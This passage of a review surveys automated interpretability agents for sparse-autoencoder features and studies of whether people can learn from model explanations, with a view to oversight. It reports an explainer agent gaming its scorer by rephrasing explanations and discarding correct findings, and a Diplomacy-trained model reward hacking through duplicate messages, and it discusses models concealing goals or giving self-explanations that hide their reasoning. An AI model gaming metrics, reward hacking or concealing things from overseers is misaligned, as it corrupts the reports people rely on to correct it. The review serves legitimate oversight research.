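Most of DAFI's lead over SAGE comes from the boundary prompts. DAFI's $\mathrm{Act}$ was 91.6%, compared with 84.6% for SAGE, but its $\mathrm{Bnd}$ was 91.2%, compared with only 72.8% for SAGE. This fits the suspicion that SAGE's explanations tend to be too narrow.

Token Change doesn't revise its descriptions, so a fairer comparison for DAFI is its own first attempt. Over 250 features, refinement raised the average output score from 32.5% to 69.5%, and the share of features that passed on all three parts from 8% to 80%. But the agent was trying to raise these scores and kept the round where they were highest, so some of the gain may come from selection.

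The pass mark matters too. If the connection had to score 5 instead of 4, only 16.4% of features would pass after refinement.

DAFI also saves notes on the revisions that worked and uses them on later features. After the agent had interpreted 120 features, the pass rate on 50 other features rose from 58% to 92%, with most of the gain after the first 20. When Liu and colleagues switched to a different model, Qwen3 1.7B, the notes raised the average output score from 41.7% to 49.0%. That average is still below the 50% a single feature needs to pass, so the method may need adapting to each new model.

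### When input and output meanings differ

For 215 of the 250 features, both the input and the output description passed. Liu and colleagues sorted these features by how the two descriptions relate.

| Relation | Share | Feature is active on | Feature promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but connected | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
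| No connection established | 7.0% | "progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" |

For 70.7% of the features, the input and output meanings differ, though in most of the published examples the difference is mild. A feature that is active on trucks promotes "freight", and one that is active on legal citations promotes "amended" and "enacted". A reader with only the input label would still have a fair idea of the output. Under the sorting instructions, a shared topic wasn't enough to count as "same meaning", which pushed close cases into the middle row. Two people who sorted 40 features independently agreed on only 70% of them. The exact figure is therefore imprecise, but the finding that the meanings often differ is probably right.

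A few examples are more worrying. One feature is active on the word "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Its Neuronpedia label mentions isolation and individualism, which would give a reader no hint of the promoted words.

Even a mild shift in meaning can matter for a safety label. A feature that is active on text about fraud, for example, might promote words for describing fraud, words of warning, or the reassuring phrases that a fraudster uses. An input label would be "fraud" in all three cases. An overseer deciding whether to suppress the feature would need to know which it was, because suppressing it could make the model less knowledgeable, less cautious or more honest. Suppressing InterpAgent's hazard feature made the model less cautious.

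DAFI's output description covers only part of this, since it records changes in the next token. Concealing a fact or sabotaging a task takes many sentences, and the evidence is often in what the model leaves out. For Dupre la Tour and Mossing's "provocative" feature, a list of promoted tokens might have included some heated words, but it wouldn't have shown that the model had started giving misaligned advice.

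Some evidence suggests that the fuller explanations help with steering. Liu and colleagues took 500 concept-feature pairs from AxBench, a public test of steering, and had a language model predict from DAFI's explanations which features would steer well. The selected features steered 23.2% better than the unfiltered set, averaged over stricter and looser selections. They also did better than features selected by an earlier method that uses only output effects. But the concepts weren't chosen for their relevance to safety, and a language model did both the selecting and the grading.

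### The human check and the cost

Nearly all of DAFI's scores depend on a language model's judgement. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote and graded the explanations. When GPT-5.6 Sol graded the same explanations, it agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions for outputs and 80.4% for connections. This agreement makes it less likely that DeepSeek's grades were biased towards its own explanations, though two language models can make the same mistakes.

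Two people with experience of SAE research also rated the explained connections for 40 features, without seeing the automatic scores or each other's ratings. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with DAFI's score, and they agreed with its pass decisions on 95% and 92.5% of features. But both raters were authors of the study, and they judged only whether an explanation was plausible given the evidence.

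All of these systems have worked on open models with at most 20 billion parameters. Nearly all of their safety results come from InterpAgent, which studied four harmful-content features and ran one refusal experiment. SAGE and DAFI chose features without regard to topic, which is a sensible way to test a method. Features for deception or hidden goals may be harder to explain, because an agent has to write short texts that activate them and they probably depend more on context.

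The other practical limit is the amount of text that language models have to read and write for each feature, which the table shows. The first two figures come from Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, and the others from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|
| One-pass explanation | 727 |
| InterpAgent | 16,867 |
| DAFI | 758,000 |
| SAGE | 796,000 |
| Claude Code, no budget limit | 13,296,000 |

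InterpAgent cost $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini, about 34 times as much as a one-pass explanation. With GPT-5.4, it would cost an estimated $0.12 per feature. At those prices, explaining a dictionary of a million features would cost between about $6,000 and $124,000. DAFI uses 45 times as many tokens per feature as InterpAgent, so it would need about 758 billion tokens to explain a dictionary of that size.

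An overseer wouldn't need to explain the whole dictionary this way. OpenAI's comparison of misaligned models narrowed 2.1 million features to ten, and running DAFI on ten features would take fewer than 8 million tokens. Iterative explainers are already practical for a shortlist, provided that another method has selected the right features.

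## An iterative agent that did not beat one-pass explanations

SAGE, InterpAgent and DAFI were all reported to score higher than one-pass explanations. Parkhamchuk and Payne built a similar agent in late 2025 through SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, but it scored only about as well as Delphi's one-pass explanations. Human experts, who could test prompts and steer the features, wrote explanations that scored much worse than both.

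### Faults in Delphi's explanations

The study used Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 20. Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features by hand against five criteria. An explanation had to cover most of the feature's activations, fit into one or two short sentences, stay accurate for edge cases and weak activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 failed at least one criterion.

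| Fault | Explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Feature 20: long lists of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Output-centric feature described by its input | 7 | Feature 11: described the activating text, but the feature anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | Feature 36: "short substrings", when the feature is active on tokens ending in "u" |
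| Unclear or too long | 3 | Feature 44: 89 words listing days and time ranges, for a pattern that a person described in 14 |

They call the first fault a lack of sensitivity. They use "sensitivity" for a property of the explanation, whereas Tian and colleagues use it for a property of the feature.

The failure rate of 38% reflects a demanding checklist and the researchers' own judgement. The sample was only 50 features, so the rate for the whole dictionary could plausibly be from 26% to 52%. Some faults would also matter more to an overseer than others. An overseer could still use a correct explanation that runs to 89 words, but an explanation that misses what a feature does to the output could lead them to suppress the wrong feature.

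### The agent and its tools

Parkhamchuk and Payne designed the agent's tools around these faults. The most useful one tested a hypothesis in four ways:

- **Positive tests** are texts that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right.
- **Negative tests** are texts that shouldn't. For a feature that seemed to respond to "video", the agent wrote sentences about music videos. They showed that the feature concerns recorded evidence and not videos in general.
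- **Contrastive tests** are pairs of texts that differ only in the element the hypothesis is about.
- **Breaking tests** are edge cases that the agent writes in order to prove its own hypothesis wrong.

The agent could also examine texts from the feature's whole activation range, look up which tokens the feature promotes, and steer the model with it. The steering tool chose a strength by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. The best strength was usually 2 or 3, and higher strengths produced gibberish. Another tool scored draft explanations during the investigation.

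The agent kept making useful discoveries and then leaving them out of its final explanation, so the researchers added a tool for saving observations. Explanations were consistently better when the agent retrieved its saved notes before writing.

Explaining each feature cost between $0.39 and $1.70, far more than with InterpAgent. At that rate, explaining the whole dictionary would cost roughly $6,400 to $28,000.

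The agent clearly did better on some features where Delphi had failed. It found the paragraph-break pattern in feature 20. It also found that feature 6 responds to nouns related to television, whereas Delphi had attributed the activity to the word "on". Parkhamchuk and Payne picked these cases as examples, so the cases don't show how often the agent repaired a bad explanation.

### Scores on 27 features

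The main comparison covered 27 features. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the explanations for both automated methods and also served as the scorer.

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The study's summary gives 58% for human experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the human figure is a detection score and the other two are averages over all three measures. The experts' average was 16 points below Delphi's, rather than the 26 points between the figures in the summary.

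The agent and Delphi each did better than the other on 13 features, so the 2.2-point difference between them is no evidence that either is better. A modest gain could also go undetected in a sample this small.

The embedding column helps to explain the experts' low scores, because this measure doesn't use a scorer model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe how it works. Software turns the explanation and each test text into vectors, $e$ and $t$, that represent their meaning. The score is the probability that a text that activates the feature, $t^+$, is more similar to the explanation than one that doesn't, $t^-$:

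$$S_{\text{emb}} = \Pr\left[\cos(e, t^+) > \cos(e, t^-)\right]$$

On this measure, the experts were less than two points behind. Their explanations were therefore about the right subjects, and most of the loss occurred when Haiku used them to classify texts. But a qualification such as "only as part of this phrase" would hardly change an embedding, so the embedding score can't show whether the experts' qualifications were correct.

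### How a fuller explanation can score worse

Feature 1 shows the problem most clearly. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5%. The human explanation, that the feature is active on "so" in "so far", "thus" in "thus far", and "to" in "to date", scored 59%.

Haiku may have noticed the individual words but missed the condition that they must be part of a phrase. The invented texts below show the effect of that mistake. The "careless" column marks a text as active if it contains "so", "thus" or "to" anywhere.

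| Text | Feature active? | Delphi's label | Human explanation, applied carefully | Human explanation, applied carelessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So far, nobody has complained. | yes | active | active | active |
| They have won every game so far. | yes | active | active | active |
| No ship has returned to date. | yes | not active (wrong) | active | active |
| She was so tired that she fell asleep. | no | not active | not active | active (wrong) |
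| He walked to the station. | no | not active | not active | active (wrong) |
| I want to leave early. | no | not active | not active | active (wrong) |

Delphi's label gets five of the six right. The human explanation gets all six if the scorer applies it carefully, but only three otherwise.

The real scores fit this account. If the test had 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, as in Paulo and colleagues' main experiments, Delphi's label led to 195 correct answers and the human explanation to 118. A careful reader would have done about equally well with either, because the human explanation also covers "so far". If the scorer found all 100 activating texts with the human explanation, it wrongly accepted 82 of the others. The word "to" is common enough to cause that many errors.

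Under the same assumption, Delphi's label got only five texts wrong, so adding "thus far" and "to date" could gain at most 2.5 points. In practice, the fuller explanation lost 38.5 points. An explainer can therefore score higher by leaving out rare cases, but an overseer may need them, as with the doctor's silence in the invented concealment example.

Parkhamchuk and Payne think this happened with many features. The strongest activations often look clean, but Parkhamchuk and Payne report that over 98% of activations are weaker and much noisier. People who studied the whole range added qualifications to cover it, and Haiku applied them badly.

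This account doesn't fit every case. The experts' explanation for feature 7, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, had seemed accurate in manual tests but scored only 30.5% for detection and 26.5% for fuzzing. A scorer that was merely confused would get about half the answers right, so something in the explanation must have led Haiku to choose the wrong texts. The explanation may have been wrong about most of the feature's activations.

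Detection scoring was unsuitable for feature 11. The experts wrote that the feature "anticipates the next token being related to applications", and their explanation scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. Detection measures how well an explanation predicts which texts activate a feature, not whether it correctly describes the feature's output. EleutherAI warned in 2024 that explanations of a feature's output need a causal test.

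### Writing for the scorer

The agent had a steering tool suited to this kind of feature, but it rarely used the tool because the results didn't raise its score. As the researchers revised its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's. On feature 7, it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased its explanation 45 times seeking a 2% improvement, without investigating further. In several runs, it reached a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one.

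A simple script did better than both the agent and Delphi by trying several styles of explanation and keeping whichever scored highest. Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that everything they tried tended towards gaming the scoring method. They also take the 0.81 correlation between the agent's scores and Delphi's as a sign that the two write in similar styles. That is weaker evidence, because even very different explainers would have correlated scores if some features were easier to explain than others.

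In 2024, EleutherAI proposed showing an explainer its own scores so that it could improve them, while noting that people's explanations don't always aim for high detection and fuzzing scores. Automated explanations have come to score higher than human ones as researchers optimised them. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations of neurons were worse than people's. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reported average simulation scores of 0.61 for automated descriptions and 0.55 for human ones. The researchers had trained their explainer on high-scoring descriptions, then had it write 25 for each neuron and kept the best. Better models and this selection may each account for some of the change.

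In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a drawback to this selection when they compared Choi and colleagues' descriptions, on other measures, with descriptions that nobody had tuned to the simulation score. The tuned descriptions were slightly better for writing new texts that activate the neuron, but clearly worse for identifying which natural texts activate it. They also more often left out other, unrelated things that the neuron responds to.

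### Poor features or poor scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that all three methods may be close to the highest score that any explanation of a given feature could reach. They grouped the features by *token concentration*, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token.

| Token concentration | Features | Human experts | Agent | Delphi | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
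| 0.5 or more | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |

The best scores fall as a feature's activity spreads over more tokens. This matters for safety, because a concealment feature active on "shredded", "wiped" and "told" would belong near the bottom of the table. But the last column contains only the best of three attempts, and the script's success shows that higher scores were possible.

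They regard the results as weak evidence that the SAE's features themselves limit how well they can be explained, because problems such as absorption and polysemanticity leave many of them without a short, accurate description. Alternatively, good descriptions may exist but score poorly. The fall in scores down the table fits both possibilities, since a concept spread over many words is also harder for a scorer to apply. The experts' low scores fit the second one better, because a messy feature should make every explanation of it score badly, but Delphi's explanations of the same features scored well.

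One way to separate the explanations is to change the SAE and keep the explainer and scorer. Delisle and Tan did this when they removed the dominant direction from the activations before training. On Pythia-1.4B, the average score of the most important features rose from 0.551 to 0.732 with one pair of models, and from 0.669 to 0.743 when the explainer and scorer swapped roles. So better features do raise scores. However, swapping the two models' roles raised the original score by 0.118 without any change to the features, so the choice of explainer and scorer matters too. (This particular repair would probably do little for Gemma 2, which hardly had the problem.)

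The opposite test is to keep the features and explanations and change the scorer. Parkhamchuk and Payne could give the experts' explanations and the same test texts to a stronger model or to people. If the new scorers did as well with these explanations as with Delphi's, the problem would be Haiku's scoring. The choice of scorer can make a large difference. When Puri and colleagues had models judge whether texts expressed a described concept, agreement with GPT-4o ranged from 9% for the smallest model to 89% for GPT-4o mini.

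Researchers could also build an artificial feature that follows a known rule, such as the one the experts proposed for "so far", and score an explanation that states the rule exactly. Any score below 100% would then be due to errors in the scoring. They could start with the "neuron puzzles" from OpenAI's 2023 project, which have known answers.

Kim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence so far that explanations often fail because of the features themselves. Three interpretability researchers used Kim and colleagues' software to diagnose the features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. When the researchers decided by hand why an explanation had failed, they attributed the failure to a noisy feature with no coherent pattern 61 times and to a pattern that the explainers had missed 20 times. But they couldn't run their own texts through the model, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that output-centric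 and polysemantic features may deserve a category separate from noise. Some of the features judged noisy could therefore have had a meaning that nobody found.

The same study also found that an automatic procedure using only the scores classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained, judged against labels that one author had settled with Claude's help. So scores can be too high for a bad feature as well as too low for a careful explanation, and the two explanations of the ceiling may both be partly right.

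### Why other studies found gains

The choice of features explains only some of the disagreement. Delphi already averaged 84% on Parkhamchuk and Payne's features, which left little room for improvement, whereas Maher and colleagues reported their gain on difficult features. But Han and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both reported gains without restricting themselves to difficult features.

The model running the agent may also matter. SAGE used GPT-5 and DAFI used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while Parkhamchuk and Payne used a small model that lost track of its earlier findings and kept refining bad hypotheses instead of starting again. A more capable model might make better use of the same tools. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando reported gains for InterpAgent even with GPT-4o mini, but the way they compared explanations favoured the revised ones, so their results don't settle the question.

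The studies probably differ most in what they measured. SAGE's largest gains were on a test that mirrors its own method, and DAFI earned credit for describing outputs and for finding the boundaries of a feature. Detection scores depend little on either of these. An agent that discovers that music videos don't activate the recorded-evidence feature scores no higher unless one of the test texts mentions a music video. Scoring Parkhamchuk and Payne's 27 sets of explanations with DAFI's measures would show whether their agent and the human experts had learned things that Delphi's scores don't reflect.

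## Two tests of whether people can use what they are told

Few researchers have taught people what a model has learned and then measured whether those people got better at a task. Two studies did this. In one, volunteers read explanations of how a model's play had changed as it learned the board game Diplomacy. Some explanations helped them, and others seemed to make them worse. In the other, four of the world's best chess players studied examples of concepts taken from the chess program AlphaZero and then solved more puzzles than before. Both tasks had known answers, which is rarely true of work on deception or hidden goals.

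### Features of a transcript

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026), Yan, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to play Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. They wanted to know how the model's behaviour changed over 25 rounds of training. There were thousands of games, and each produced about 50,000 tokens of text, so nobody could read them all.

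The researchers gave the transcripts of the model they had trained to a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and recorded which of 262,000 SAE features were active in Gemma. They did not look at the trained model's own activations, so the features describe the text that the player wrote. They can show that the player started using royal titles, but not what was happening inside the player when it did so. This method would miss a plan that left no trace in the player's messages, diary or written reasoning.

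The researchers calculated how each feature's activation on the player's own words changed with training. A language model labelled the features that changed most. A language model then wrote one hypothesis for each group of related features, in a grouping step the researchers call *Meta-Autointerp*. For example, it combined four features, including ones for Napoleon, aristocratic titles and empire, into the hypothesis that the player increasingly adopts an imperial persona. For comparison, the researchers had language models summarise the games and propose hypotheses from the summaries, without using features.

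### Experts and model judges disagreed

Three people who had built the Diplomacy training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each had come from. They scored each one 1 (yes) or 0 (no) on whether it was helpful and on whether it was clear enough to apply to new examples.

Yan and colleagues then tested whether the hypotheses helped three language models tell which of two excerpts came from later in training. Each model saw two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and chose the later one with and without the hypothesis. The last column of the table shows how many hypotheses made the models significantly more accurate.

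| Source of the hypotheses | Experts: helpful | Experts: clear | Helped the model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Groups of features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

Grouping helped by both measures. Part of the advantage could have come from discarding dull features before grouping, so the researchers applied the same filter to single features. With the model judges, the filtered single features did better than the unfiltered ones, but still not as well as groups.

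The experts rated the hypotheses from summaries highest, but these helped the models least. The experts were judging whether a hypothesis was worth exploring, not whether it would help someone classify an excerpt. A developer would want to know whether "the player increasingly proposes peace just before attacking", for example, but a hypothesis like that is hard to apply to an excerpt of 250 tokens.

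The models' task was also easier than it sounds, because the researchers chose one excerpt in each pair to show the behaviour in the hypothesis and drew the other at random. A judge given the hypothesis "imperial persona increases with training" only had to find the excerpt with an emperor in it, which is close to a detection test. When the researchers drew both excerpts at random, the average gain from feature-based hypotheses was similar (7 points instead of 8), but the 90% comes from the version with chosen excerpts.

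### The volunteers

In the second user study, 32 volunteers did the same task and gave 277 responses on 18 hypotheses, 12 from groups of features and 6 from summaries. Each volunteer judged up to five pairs of excerpts, once without a hypothesis and once with one. Yan and colleagues believe that nobody had tested before whether SAE features help people with a practical task.

Without a hypothesis, the volunteers were right 48% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The table shows some of the results with a hypothesis.

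| Hypothesis about the player | Source | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims territory as "mine" and "yours" more often | Features | 100% | +52 |
| Focuses more on attacking Germany | Summaries | 89% | +41 |
| Adopts an imperial persona more often | Features | 83% | +35 |
| Reflects more on its own manipulation | Features | 60% | +12 |
| Hides aggression behind peaceful messages more often | Summaries | 25% | −23 |
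| Writes in foreign languages more often | Features | 20% | −28 |
| Has less trouble submitting its orders | Summaries | 0% | −48 |

Seven of the 12 feature-based hypotheses improved accuracy, compared with one of the six from summaries. The average change was about +9 points for the feature-based hypotheses, about −17 for those from summaries, and almost zero across all 18.

The individual figures are very uncertain. If half of the 277 responses came with a hypothesis, each hypothesis received about eight answers, and luck alone would typically shift its accuracy by about 18 points. The results are more spread out than that, so some effects are probably real, but we can't be sure which. All 18 changes are also measured from the same 48%, even though the study was designed to compare each pair of excerpts with itself. Some hypotheses may have come with easier excerpts.

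### How an interesting explanation can make people worse

Yan and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results. First, some behaviours were missing from the excerpts. For example, several pairs for the hypothesis about foreign languages contained no foreign language. Second, other behaviours were too subtle for volunteers to spot in a short text, especially in a survey that took about ten minutes.

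Both reasons explain why a hypothesis might not help, but not why accuracy would fall well below 50%. People who find no clue should guess, and guessing gets half the answers right. To do much worse, they have to be following a clue in the wrong direction.

The direction of the hypothesis may have confused the volunteers. Three of the 18 hypotheses described a behaviour that decreases with training, and accuracy on these was 25%, 20% and 0%. Someone who spots a tool error in one excerpt has to choose the other excerpt as the later one, and some volunteers may have chosen the one with the error instead. Accuracy was also low (29%) for the hypothesis that garbled text becomes more common. Most people would expect training to make it less common, so some volunteers may have trusted that expectation over the hypothesis. With so few answers, these explanations are only guesses, but they would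 be easy to test by rewording the hypotheses.

Even a true hypothesis that the reader understands perfectly may be of little use for judging one short text. Suppose a behaviour appears in 10% of early excerpts and 30% of late ones, and the reader must use it to tell which excerpt in a random early-late pair is the late one. In 27% of pairs, only the late excerpt shows the behaviour, and in 7%, only the early one does. In the other 66%, the reader has to guess. The reader will therefore be right 60% of the time (27% plus half of 66%). An overseer who could count the behaviour over a thousand excerpts would see the change clearly, so the same explanation can be good for monitoring a training run but poor for judging a single answer.

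The volunteers did badly with the hypothesis closest to a safety concern, which was about hiding aggression behind peaceful messages. A reader has to compare what the player promised with what it then did to recognise this behaviour, and a short excerpt often won't include both. The volunteers did somewhat better with the hypothesis about the player reflecting on its own manipulation, because a single diary entry can reveal that.

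### What the features helped the researchers find

The features were more useful to the researchers, who knew the environment and could read whole transcripts. One feature showed that the player was sending duplicate messages. The cause was easy to find because the researchers had given the player a small reward for each message it sent during certain phases of the game. This is *reward hacking*, getting reward in a way that the designers didn't intend.

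While looking into this, they noticed that the player had also begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A second feature tracked these entries, and a simple text search confirmed both patterns. Training the player to repeat itself in one place seems to have made it repeat itself in another. A developer who checked only the actions that earn reward would have missed the diary entries.

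Features also helped to explain a second training run that failed to improve. From about the sixth round, a classifier using 20 features could tell the two runs apart, whereas their rewards only diverged at the ninth. The researchers traced most of the difference to one feature, which was active when the player correctly used the tool for ending a phase of the game. In the failing run, the player never learned to use that tool.

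In both cases, the researchers used the feature to decide where to look, then checked the transcripts. The auditors who searched for a hidden objective had used features in much the same way, but the volunteers could not check anything.

Language models may also be able to use such hypotheses where people struggle. The researchers added ten hypotheses, with examples, to the instructions of an untrained copy of the player, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report this increase as statistically significant, but their calculation matches 20 games per condition, while they describe only ten. With ten games, the increase would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance.

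### Finding concepts that chess players don't have

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person, so it may use ideas that no human player has. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find some of these ideas and teach them to people.

When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. The researchers assumed that it prefers one continuation to another because of some concept, and that this concept is a direction $v$ in its activations. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at step $t$ of the continuation AlphaZero prefers, and $z_t^-$ those of a worse one. They looked for a direction that is more present in the better continuation at every step:

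$$v \cdot z_t^+ \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

Among the directions that satisfy this inequality, they favoured those with few non-zero entries. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the inequality. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since these were likely to involve something difficult.

This produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered twice. The first filter was *teachability*. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

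The second filter was *novelty*. The researchers ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main directions in each set of activations. They then measured how well the first $k$ directions from each set could reconstruct the concept:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Bigl\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Bigr\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Bigl\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Bigr\rVert^2$$

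The score is positive if AlphaZero's games give the better reconstruction. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

This measure doesn't prove that a concept is new to people. A player might know an idea that rarely comes up in recorded games. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective, because almost any new chess idea will resemble a familiar one when someone puts it into words.

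### Teaching the grandmasters

The four players had all held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts in three phases:

1. They solved four puzzles for each concept, which gave a baseline.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred moves and continuations.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

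| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, provoked the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then moved it to that same square. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the opponent's king and later allows AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen and come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of the four new ones afterwards.

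The researchers describe this concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term goals. That would fit a great deal of chess, and they warn that their descriptions may not capture the concepts fully. A player given only this description would probably have learned very little, so the examples may have taught something the researchers couldn't put into words.

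### How much the players learned

The sample was tiny, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably still real, but much less certain than they report.

The larger problem is that the study had no control group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's strange moves, the players may have become more willing to consider strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. They did have a good control when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. In a similar control with people, some grandmasters would have studied random positions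 before solving the same puzzles. Without one, we can't tell whether the players learned these concepts or just learned to play a little more like AlphaZero.

Other problems could have hidden some learning. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another. It also describes a player who seemed not to learn a concept about valuing space over material. The player found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but in a later one rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because the opponent could keep an extra pawn.

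If the players did learn the concepts, then people can learn some ideas that only a machine had used, and those ideas are not alien concepts. But the study can't show how common such ideas are, because the researchers had discarded nearly all the candidates for being hard to teach even to another version of AlphaZero. They also chose the people most likely to succeed, so an overseer with ordinary knowledge of a subject might learn nothing from the same examples.

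### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to avoid having to describe AlphaZero's concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for machine concepts. They argue that even when a machine seems to share a human concept, its version will differ in ways that a familiar word hides. For example, researchers once used the name "sentiment neuron" for a neuron that tracked whether reviews were positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give it a new name, such as "sentiment$_M$", to remind readers that they don't yet know what it means.

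This seems sensible for safety features. People who read "deception" will assume they know what the feature does, while "deception$_M$" might prompt them to check. But they can't learn from a new name how the machine's concept differs from theirs. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. They also agree that it may be possible to use a longer description in ordinary words instead of a new name, but say it would be too clumsy to combine with other ideas the way we combine "house" and "boat".

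Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. To learn which answers Gemma rates highly, they had it score its own answers and trained a word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, Gemma refused to give one. A person could learn from this that Gemma tends to rate refusals poorly.

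In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked a small Gemma model what its new words meant. To check an answer, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's description of it and measured whether the model still behaved the same way. In the table, 100% means the model's responses showed the concept as strongly as the training examples did.

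| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions worked well on the model, but they would not always work for people. The description of "wrong answers" specifies random words, random characters and spelling mistakes. It scored very highly because it made the model's answers even more wrong than the training examples. A person who read it would expect gibberish and might not look for fluent but false answers.

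A scorer could understand a word in an explanation even when a person wouldn't. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because it means brevity to both models but not to people.

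Both papers evaluated these words by their effects on models. Neither tested whether people who learned a new word could predict what a model would do.

### Explanation through conversation

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that models should explain themselves in conversation, so that a person who doesn't understand an explanation can ask about it. The model would keep track of what the user knows and adapt its explanations, and the user would gradually form a better picture of the model. This could help with the problem the Diplomacy volunteers faced, since someone confused by "decreases with training" could ask which excerpt the phrase refers to.

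The paper acknowledges that this approach is hard to evaluate, because the user's questions become part of the method and a computer can't easily stand in for the user. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that two people may reach different conclusions because they asked different questions, which makes results hard to reproduce. It also warns that a model's fluent account of its reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer. This is a serious objection for safety work, because the model giving the explanation may be hiding something from the person asking. The paper that proposes the approach says it isn't suited to every use and suggests pursuing it while models are still largely cooperative.

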